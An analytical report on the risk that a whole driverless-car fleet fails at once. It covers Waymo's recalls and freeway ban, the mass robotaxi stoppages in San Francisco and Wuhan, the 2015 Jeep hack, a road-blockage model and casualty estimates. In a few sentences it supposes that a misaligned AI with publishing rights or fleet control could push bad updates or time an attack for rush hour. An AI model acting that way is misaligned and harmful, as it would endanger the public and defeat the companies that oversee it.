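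Waymo had put the release on most of its cars by mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company sent a correction to all 3,067 cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone.

In November 2026 NHTSA began asking whether Waymo's repair had failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A company can send a repair to every car within two weeks and still take much longer to find out whether it works.

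### Why several cars made the same mistake on one day

Waymo's failures at roadworks were more serious because they happened at freeway speeds. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

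Those are 13 entries in 38 days. If they had been independent accidents, the chance of seven or more on any given day would have been about one in twelve million, so they were evidently not independent. A construction site stays in place for hours, so every car that passes encounters nearly the same layout of cones and signs, and cars with the same software are likely to misread it in the same way. This common-mode failure is milder than a faulty update that disables the whole fleet, because a car has to reach the site before it can make the mistake. But it gives some reason to doubt that cars on different streets will fail one at a time.

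Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and updated them all between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also worked on identifying planned roadworks in advance and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, before it had finished the update.

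### The recalls and freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from such lanes, but three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened the limits again, and by 11 November all 4,488 cars had the new restrictions. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven entries.

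The first restriction may have failed because such a limit depends on knowing which lanes are closed, and road crews can close a lane at short notice. Keeping cars off freeways altogether doesn't require that knowledge.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. These were apparently not the three cars of 9 November. The DMV also cited a car in San Francisco that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on 6 November. It said both incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

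The San Francisco incident also shows how little authority people near a driverless car may have over it. Several officers had to block the car's path with their own vehicles, and the highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The DMV could keep the whole fleet off freeways only by ordering the company to do it. Waymo went further than the order required and suspended driverless freeway trips in all its American markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The cars kept working on ordinary streets.

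Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering the whole fleet. One was for the closed lanes and still had no permanent fix. The other followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car correctly stopped for an officer's signal. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The software had stopped following the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. Waymo knows of no other crash caused by this flaw, Tiền Phong reports, but all 4,488 cars had it.

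Waymo started sending out the correction for hand signals in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The freeway restrictions reached every car within about two days of the last incident. A company can evidently restrict its fleet much faster than it can improve how the cars drive, which helps if the cars can avoid the danger. It would help less if the cars were dangerous on every street, because the company would then have to stop the service.

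### Would a gradual release catch a shared flaw?

Waymo sends new software to its cars in stages, so that a serious fault might show up before every car has the update. This should work well for faults that appear within hours, but it works badly for rare ones. In the school bus recall, for example, the first known incident came after Waymo had released the software widely.

A trial on a small number of cars can miss a rare flaw like the one behind the freeway entries. Between 1 October and 9 November the fleet drove at most about 34 million miles, so its cars entered a closed freeway lane about once every 3 million miles. If a company first tried new software with the same flaw on 100 cars, they would drive about 134,000 miles a week between them and take more than five months, on average, to make the mistake once. A company that releases software every few weeks won't wait that long, so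 it also needs simulations and tests on closed roads, which work only if somebody thinks of the situation beforehand.

Waymo's cars can have these flaws and still drive as well as people. Waymo says that over 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had, and the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. But a good average is weak evidence against a rare flaw that all the cars share, as the failure of the Airbus A330's flight computers showed.

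### The 2015 Jeep hack

An intruder can also send a car commands. In 2010, researchers from two American universities reported locking a car's brakes from a laptop plugged into its dashboard port. Critics and carmakers played this down because the researchers had to be inside the car, so in 2011 the same team did it remotely (Ornes, 2020, *How to hack a self-driving car*).

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while they sat at home. They then scanned for other vehicles with the same weakness and found 2,695 on the road. Miller later wrote that they could have chosen any of 1.4 million vehicles across the United States. Ornes may be right that hacking all 2,695 at once would not have been difficult, but the researchers demonstrated control of only one car, and nobody has publicly shown that an intruder could steer thousands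 together.

Jeep issued a software patch, which owners had to install from a USB stick or have a dealer install. Many people skip repairs like that. Over-the-air updates largely solve this problem because a company can now correct every connected car within days.

### What has changed in vehicle security since

Carmakers have since put more barriers between a car's entertainment system and the network that controls its brakes and steering. They also sign their updates digitally so that a car can reject software from anyone else. Regulators in Europe and several other places now require carmakers to manage the risk of hacking, and many carmakers pay outsiders to find weaknesses. At a contest in 2019, two researchers got into a Tesla through its web browser and won the car, and Tesla soon fixed the flaw.

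These measures make it harder to break into one car, but an intruder may be able to send commands to many cars through the manufacturer's servers. In 2024 a group that included the security researcher Sam Curry found a flaw in Kia's web systems that let them locate, unlock and start any of millions of cars using only its number plate. Better protection inside the cars would not have helped, because the flaw was in Kia's servers. The group could not steer or brake the cars, and Kia fixed the flaw after they reported it.

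A digital signature shows that an update came from the company, but not that it is safe. It doesn't protect against an engineer's mistake, or against a misaligned AI that has permission to publish software. In October 2025 Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, sent a faulty update to some of its hybrid Wranglers. No hacker was involved, but some of the cars lost power while people were driving them.

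## What happens if a fleet stops all at once?

A driverless car that stops in the road does little damage by itself. In the formula for harm, n × (e + c × T), the energy term e is usually small, so the harm depends mostly on how many cars are in the way and for how long. Companies design their cars to stop when they can't safely continue, which works well enough when one car stops. Since December 2025, large numbers of cars have stopped together at least three times.

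### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes, and it waits for the answer.

This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual number and the answers slowed. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m., told cars to park or return to the depot, and reopened the next day wherever the power was back.

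Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Suppose 20 of them are free to help San Francisco and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars would hardly wait, but at 50 the queue would grow by ten cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait almost four minutes for help. The queue would eventually stop growing, but only because stuck cars don't reach more junctions where they might need help.

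Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo says some of these had ordinary causes such as traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo didn't give the average length of a stop. If it was ten minutes, about 24 cars were stopped at any one time on average, with more in the early evening. According to CBS News, there were 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions.

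According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5.46 p.m. that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. She replied at 8.24 p.m. that all the locations were clear. Waymo later said it knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand. It mentioned no injuries in its filing, but the commission hadn't asked about them.

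Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Both could be true, because a failing network would also delay answers to those requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Both changes should help in another blackout, but they would help less if a different problem made hundreds of cars ask for help at once, since Waymo's announced remedies did not include more remote assistants.

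### Wuhan, March 2026

At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars had stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. TechNode reports that emergency buttons in the cars failed and that the customer service lines were busy. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey. Police and Baidu staff freed the last passengers in the early hours of 1 April.

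Police reported no injuries, but luck played a part. According to TechNode, the stopped cars led to several rear-end collisions. The risk from stopping on a fast road is not small, because a lorry may hit the car from behind.

Police blamed a "system failure". By July neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely to have failed than the driving software. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost their connection to the servers and stopped where they were.

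One passenger's account, reported by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, fits that explanation. His car drove itself to the side of the road at about 10 p.m., so it could apparently still steer and navigate. If the other cars could too, they stopped in traffic because Baidu had designed them to respond to the fault that way, and a different design could have let them pull over first.

Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service on 1 April, and the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences until they had reviewed the industry. The cars came back to a few outer districts around the beginning of August. In September Baidu still hadn't explained what had gone wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily (2026). The roads were clear within hours, but the city was without the service for four months. That did little harm because people could take other taxis, but they might not have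 that option in a city that had come to rely on driverless ones.

### San Francisco, July 2026

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park at the northern tip of San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). There is no official count. One witness saw about 20 stuck cars, while Waymo said there were "several". *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear the cars.

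At least one Waymo car caught fire that night after driving over a firework, but nobody reported an injury. Waymo promised to learn from the evening but announced no specific remedy. One obvious remedy would be to keep cars with a low charge away from large events.

Many people in the area also lost their phone signal. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help. He added that even if the cars are connected, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 of them at the same time.

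In each of the three stoppages, the cars ran short of something they all needed: answers in December, charge in July and probably a connection in Wuhan. These shortages, rather than the cars' ability to drive, seem to have been the main problem. Tests of how well a single car drives would be unlikely to reveal them.

### How many stopped cars does it take to block a road?

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates when stopped cars block a road completely. The paper is about hacked cars, but the geometry is the same whatever stops them.

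The researchers first simulated traffic on a three-lane loop, which kept the number of cars constant. Each simulated driver adjusted her speed to the gap ahead and how fast it was closing. She changed lanes if that helped her and her neighbours drive at the speeds they preferred. After 100 seconds, the researchers froze a random selection of cars, and the remaining drivers tried to get past. The researchers varied the traffic from 1 to 150 cars per kilometre in each lane, and the share of frozen cars from none to all.

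Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs. In the rest, it dropped sharply, to about 400 cars an hour in each lane. The researchers froze a large share of the cars in many runs, so the 85% is not a forecast. The outcome depended on the density of frozen cars and hardly at all on how many others were still moving.

In the simulations, the road closed at once if the stopped cars happened to line up across every lane. Physicists call this percolation, meaning that separate obstacles join into a barrier that reaches from one side to the other. An ordinary traffic jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle, and faster in heavy traffic.

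The probability of such a barrier follows from the positions of the cars. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if they are too close together for another car to weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set this distance, s, at 14 metres from centre to centre, which is twice the 7 metres a car takes up in dense traffic. If each car is equally likely to be anywhere on a road of length L, the chance that the two are at least s apart is (1 − s/L)². The chance that they block both lanes is therefore:

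p = 1 − (1 − s/L)² = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

To close a road with ℓ lanes, one car from each lane has to line up with the next. That takes ℓ − 1 blocking pairs in a row, with a probability of p^(ℓ−1). If each lane has n stopped cars, there are n^ℓ ways to pick one from each lane, and the road stays open only if none of these combinations lines up. So the chance that the road is closed is:

P = 1 − (1 − p^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

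On a 1-kilometre road with 6 stopped cars in each lane, s/L is 0.014 and p is about 0.0278. With two lanes there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of cars, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.9722^36, or about 0.36, so the probability that the road is closed is about 64%. With three lanes there are 216 combinations, but each has a chance of only 0.0278², or about 0.00077, of blocking the road, so the probability of closure falls to about 15%.

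| Stopped cars per km in each lane | Chance that 1 km of two-lane road is closed | Chance that 1 km of three-lane road is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

The probability climbs this steeply because doubling the number of stopped cars gives four times as many combinations that could block a two-lane road and eight times as many that could block a three-lane road. One stopped car is enough to block a single-lane road.

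The formula treats the combinations as independent, which isn't quite right because each car belongs to many of them. It still matched the simulations very closely, and it did equally well when the researchers took the positions of real cars from US Department of Transportation recordings and picked some at random to stop.

### Blocking Manhattan

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They calculated each street's chance of closing from its length and number of lanes, closed streets at random with those probabilities, and checked which junctions a driver could still reach.

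Fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars had little effect on the city as a whole, and over 95% of street segments stayed open. But individual districts could, by chance, be affected much more. In one run, 2,500 cars closed more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the road network broke into separate pieces, the two largest similar in size, and drivers could no longer get across the city. That is roughly a tenth of the cars that would fit on the streets bumper to bumper, or 30% of the cars on the road in moderate traffic. At 20 per kilometre, almost every road was blocked.

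Blocked streets also cut people off from emergency services. People at nearly every junction could still reach a hospital and a fire station with up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, but access fell sharply once the road network broke up. Above about 30 cars per kilometre in each lane, people could reach a hospital only from junctions that had one. The fairly even spread of hospitals and fire stations over Manhattan didn't help much, because even a short trip needs an open road.

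### Are today's fleets large enough?

Driverless fleets are still far too small to break up a city's road network in this way. Suppose the part of San Francisco that lost power has 1,000 kilometres of traffic lanes, which is probably an underestimate. If all 829 Waymo cars had stopped there at once, there would have been about 0.8 cars per kilometre of lane, a sixteenth of the density that breaks up Manhattan's network. Wuhan's fleet is even more spread out. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it at more than 1,000 cars, and FintecDaily puts the service area at 3,000 square kilometres, which works out to about one car for every three square kilometres.

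If Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars were in Manhattan, it would be a little less than twice the 2,500 below which a stoppage hardly affected the city. If Waymo's San Francisco fleet grew by 50% a year, about as fast as its whole fleet has grown lately, it would take about seven years to grow sixteenfold. It may never get that large, because a taxi company only needs enough cars to meet demand.

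There are already enough privately owned cars to block a city's streets if all of one maker's cars stopped at once. When Vivek and colleagues wrote, Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. They estimated that disabling all of one maker's cars during rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network, and that disabling two makers' cars would have a more than 95% chance. These figures are too high for a fault that spreads by network, since many older cars have no connection and a maker's models don't all run the same software. They also apply only to rush hour. A malfunction would happen then only by chance, but an attacker or a misaligned AI could wait for it.

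The researchers also suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If a city had 20 networks with 5% of the cars each, losing one would have less than a 10% chance of cutting the streets into disconnected parts. A driverless fleet that takes its software and instructions from one company has no such division unless the company builds it in.

### Why a few dozen cars caused so much trouble

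The real stoppages disrupted traffic at densities far below the model's threshold, mainly because cars in the model stop at random places, whereas real ones stop close together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

The density of stopped cars on a street matters more to the people stuck there than the citywide average. If the 20 or so cars the witness saw in the Presidio had been spread at random along 1 kilometre of two-lane road, ten to a lane, the formula would give a 94% chance of a complete blockage. For a fixed number of stopped cars, assuming random placement therefore understates the damage where they gather and overstates it elsewhere. Causing a citywide collapse by accident is probably harder than the model suggests, and causing a local one is probably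 much easier.

Vivek and colleagues also left junctions out of the model, after calculating that, with stopped cars placed at random, this would miss only about one blocked junction in all of Manhattan. That is reasonable if cars are equally likely to stop anywhere along a street. But in San Francisco the cars stopped because the traffic lights were dark, so they stopped at junctions, where one car can hold up two streets. The model underestimates the disruption from failures like that.

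It is also too optimistic because it counts only roads that are completely closed. In the researchers' separate simulation of a grid like Manhattan's, traffic slowed well before the network broke up. They estimated that disruptive jams usually begin at about 5 stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The queue behind a single stopped car can also grow until it blocks the next junction.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that nobody tows or restarts a stopped car, so it describes the first minutes better than the following hours. Most of Waymo's stopped cars in December drove on by themselves. Towing helps less in severe gridlock, though, because the tow trucks have to use the same roads. The model also assumes that all the cars stop at the same instant, as they might after a bad command, while Waymo's 1,593 stops were spread over eleven hours.

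In the model, drivers also never drive on the pavement, use the oncoming lanes or push a car aside. Real drivers do all of these when desperate enough, and fire crews have more reason to than most. The estimates of lost access to hospitals and fire stations are therefore probably too high for emergency vehicles, at least on streets with wide pavements.

### Should a car that is unsure stop or keep going?

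A disaster might make a fleet stop at the worst time. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights, overload the mobile network and fill the roads with people, while the city needed every fire engine it had. Koopman said the December stoppage "would have been a problem" in an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail. He wants regulators to make companies prove they can cope with one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

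William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues instead that the December jams came from too much human involvement, and that Waymo's cars could have handled the dark traffic lights and pulled over safely if people had trusted them to. His argument has some force, because a car that can always get out of the way on its own doesn't need a connection or staff to do it. Extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection, and even a large team can help only so many cars at once.

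The confirmations still have some value, which depends on how the cars would fail without them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Suppose that, without remote checks, one crossing in 10,000 would end in a crash. Then 7,000 crossings would cause 0.7 crashes on average, which many people would accept to keep the streets clear for fire engines. But if a software update had left every car with the same flaw in how it handled dark junctions, the rate might be one in 100, or about 70 crashes in a day. The remote assistant might then be the only check that didn't share the flaw.

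## How many people could be hurt if a whole fleet drove dangerously?

A driverless fleet that drove dangerously could kill people, whereas one that stopped would mostly delay them. Most of the harm would come from energy, the term e in the formula, and would happen within minutes, because a car that has crashed hard usually can't drive on and crash again. Nothing like this has ever happened, so every estimate of the deaths is calculated from assumptions.

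### Consumer Watchdog's 3,000 deaths

In the best-known estimate, hackers who attacked one carmaker's internet-connected cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The figure comes from *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report that the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog produced after working for five months with unnamed car-industry engineers. It is for ordinary cars, not driverless ones.

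The calculation starts from four inputs:

- The hackers infect 80% of the vulnerable cars.
- About 7% of American cars are on the road at the busiest time.
- With their brakes and airbags disabled, 80% of the infected cars on the road crash.
- One person dies for every 200 crashes, as in ordinary American traffic.

Multiplying these together gives 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 / 200, or about one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. A large carmaker sells around three million cars a year in the United States. If the flaw affected one year's cars, about 670 people would die.

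Consumer Watchdog then raised the rate to one death per 1,000 cars, which gives 3,000 deaths. It argued that crashes would be deadlier without airbags, with hackers trying to cause as much damage as possible and with ambulances overwhelmed. It called the higher rate a reasonable assumption but gave no calculation for it, although the increase accounts for more than three-quarters of the deaths. The higher rate amounts to one death in every 45 crashes instead of one in 200.

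Some increase over the average of one in 200 seems reasonable, because that average includes many minor collisions and most drivers brake before they hit something. The attack would also cause about 134,000 crashes within minutes. Waymo cites 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, so the attack would cause more than eight days' worth of crashes, and some of the injured would wait a long time for help.

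The assumption that 80% of the infected cars would crash is harder to defend, and it has no source. Many cars at rush hour are moving slowly or stopped, and a driver without brakes can often still steer. If only 8% crashed, the same calculation would give 300 deaths. Consumer Watchdog also didn't estimate how likely such an attack was, and the researchers who hacked a Jeep in 2015 had shown control of only one car. According to Security Magazine's *Report Warns of Possible Mass Casualties from Automotive Cyberattacks* (2019), NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the work and that it relies on "data, science and facts", but its statement gave no figure of its own.

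### A year's road deaths in ten minutes

In *Tesla (or Google) and the risk of massively distributed physical terrorist attacks*, Rinesi (2017) asked readers to imagine a year's worth of road deaths happening in several countries within ten minutes. He offered this as an illustration and gave no calculation to support it.

Suppose about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. At Consumer Watchdog's higher rate, an attack would need 40 million vulnerable cars to kill that many people at once, and at its lower rate 180 million. The 2.9 million Teslas that NHTSA is investigating would be far too few. Rinesi also asked how public transport would cope if many of a city's cars were unusable for days after an attack. That is a more realistic worry, because the cars would only have to stop.

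No later estimate of deaths seems to have replaced Consumer Watchdog's. Vivek and his colleagues calculated how many streets would close but did not estimate deaths. According to Ornes, most of the attacks Vivek has studied end with the hacked cars standing still as obstacles.

### An estimate with every assumption showing

A simple formula makes it easier to see where such numbers come from:

deaths = V × m × f × d

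V is the number of vehicles in the fleet, m is the share of them that are moving, f is the share of moving vehicles that fail together, and d is the number of deaths per failing vehicle. The estimate below uses these values:

- V is 4,488 for Waymo's present fleet, which is a count, and ten million for an imaginary future fleet of driverless taxis that all run one company's software.
- m is 40%. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day, which takes 9.5 hours at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour.
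- f is 100% if a bad command or update takes effect everywhere at once. It is 0.5% if the cars share a flaw that only an unusual scene triggers. On 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes, they made up about 0.2% of the fleet, or 0.5% of the cars moving at a typical moment.
- d is one in 200 at the low end and one in ten at the high end. Both values assume that every failing car crashes.

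The low value of d comes from official crash records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses police reports from the cities where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. Human drivers had 900,509 crash involvements there in four years, and 4,895 of these, or about one in 184, were in fatal crashes. The high value is a guess for cars that hit people or other vehicles at high speed without braking. Ordinary crash statistics are a poor guide to such crashes because someone usually brakes.

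For Waymo's fleet with every moving car failing, the low estimate is 4,488 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.005, or about nine deaths.

| Fleet and failure | Cars failing | Deaths at one in 200 | Deaths at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo today, flaw with a rare trigger | 9 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Waymo today, every moving car | 1,800 | 9 | 180 |
| Ten million cars, flaw with a rare trigger | 20,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ten million cars, every moving car | 4 million | 20,000 | 400,000 |

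Fleet size affects the result most, but it is easy to count. Among the uncertain inputs, the share of cars that fail together matters most, because its two values differ by a factor of 200, compared with a factor of 20 for d. The share of cars moving can't exceed 100%, so raising it would multiply the result by at most 2.5.

All the dangerous driving faults that Waymo has reported so far belong in the rows for a rare trigger, because every car can have a flaw without every car triggering it at once. NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo's school bus software fix covers 2,895 cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, yet Waymo had reported no collisions when it filed the recall for that fix. Even the one-in-200 rate is probably too high for flaws like this, because most cars that pass a school bus or enter a closed lane don't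 hit anything.

In a deliberate attack, the share of cars that fail and the deaths per car would probably rise together. A person or misaligned AI that could command every car could also choose how fast and where the cars drove, so the figures of 180 and 400,000 deaths fit misuse and misalignment better than malfunction.

The figures for ten million cars are even rougher. Four million failing cars would be about a fifth of the 19 million vehicles that Consumer Watchdog estimates are on American roads at the busiest time. Some would hit one another, so the number of crashes would be perhaps a tenth lower than the number of failing cars. Even so, more than half a year's worth of police-reported crashes would happen within minutes. Hospitals could not treat that many people, so the low estimate of 20,000 deaths is probably too low if all those cars crashed.

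The number of deaths would also depend on how much of the day the cars are driven. Private cars are parked about 95% of the time, so under the same assumptions ten million of them would cause only an eighth as many deaths as ten million taxis. Driverless taxis are efficient because they spend so much of the day moving, but this also means more of them could do harm at any given moment.

### What keeps the number down

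If a bad order changes only where the cars go, their own collision avoidance still protects people. In Santa Monica, a child ran into the road between queuing vehicles, and a Waymo car going 17 miles an hour braked but still hit her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises federal investigators' preliminary findings.

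Low speeds also make crashes less deadly. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost seven times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25. As long as Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, one death per ten failing cars is a very pessimistic assumption, unless the failure also makes them ignore speed limits.

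Other drivers and pedestrians can get out of the way, at least when only a few cars drive dangerously. This would be harder if a fifth of the traffic became dangerous at once. Some driverless cars would be empty, so they would have no passengers to injure, but they could still hit pedestrians. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes Teoh studied carried nobody.

One over-the-air update may change both the driving software and its safeguards. Suppose that, in the worst case for ten million cars, a separate braking system with its own sensors and code prevented 90% of the crashes. The estimated death toll would fall from 400,000 to 40,000. If the faulty update also disabled that system, the estimate would go back to 400,000.

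A person can also undo a safeguard. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to check whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, Land Line reports. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

### How safe driverless cars are on ordinary days

The case for accepting some risk of a fleet-wide disaster is that driverless cars may prevent many ordinary crashes. Nearly all the good evidence comes from Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and most of its competitors don't.

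By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, were avoiding about one serious crash every eight days, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

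Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In insurance records covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver's, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The gap was almost as large compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Waymo also took part in that research.

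The IIHS preprint is a useful check because its authors don't work for Waymo. A driverless car company has to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't tell the police about real crashes. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read 736 accounts of crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo operation. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate for all reportable crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

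The benefit was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was very little data, Waymo did about as well as people. Driving conditions may also matter. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study, not limited to Waymo, in which automated cars had fewer accidents in most situations but about five times as many at dawn and dusk and twice as many while turning.

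Empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, explain part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. A bigger obstacle to applying these results more widely is that they leave out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most worrying failures.

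Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to test whether its cars cause fewer fatal crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS data, people would have been involved in fatal crashes only about six times in 271 million miles, so a difference of a few could be luck. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit him and drove away. He died, but few people would blame the Waymo car.

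### How often could a disaster happen before it cancelled the benefit?

Suppose that automation saved 30,000 American lives a year. That would be three-quarters of the assumed 40,000 deaths, so driverless cars would have to do nearly all the driving and prevent deaths about as well as Waymo's prevent injuries. Dividing the lives saved each year by the deaths in one disaster gives the break-even frequency, which is how often such disasters would have to happen to cancel the benefit. It is ten times a year for a disaster that killed 3,000 people and about once in 33 years for one that killed a million.

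By this calculation, Consumer Watchdog's scenario would be a poor reason to reject automation even if it happened every year. But the calculation can mislead, because it compares the benefit of automating almost all driving with the harm from a disaster in a fleet of any size. A fair comparison would estimate the benefit and the harm for the same fleet.

Ten million driverless taxis, each covering 190 miles a day, would drive about 690 billion miles a year. That is 22% of the 3.2 trillion miles that all American vehicles drove in 2022, so their share of the 30,000 lives saved would be about 6,500 a year. The worst case in the table, with 400,000 deaths, would cancel 61 years of that benefit. A case with 20,000 deaths would cancel about three years, and a flaw with a rare trigger that killed 2,000 people would cancel less than four months.

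Fleet size does not affect these intervals, because doubling the fleet doubles both the lives saved and the lives at risk. On the same assumptions, Waymo's present fleet would save about three lives a year, so a failure that killed 180 people would again cancel about 60 years of benefit. The intervals depend instead on the share of the fleet that fails together and how deadly each failure is.

### Why the average may not settle the matter

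Nobody knows how often a fleet-wide disaster would happen, and we can't learn this soon enough from a good safety record. Even if the yearly chance stayed constant, we would need about 180 years without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that one happens less than once in 60 years. Companies also change their software every few weeks, so even a long record would mostly describe versions no longer in use.

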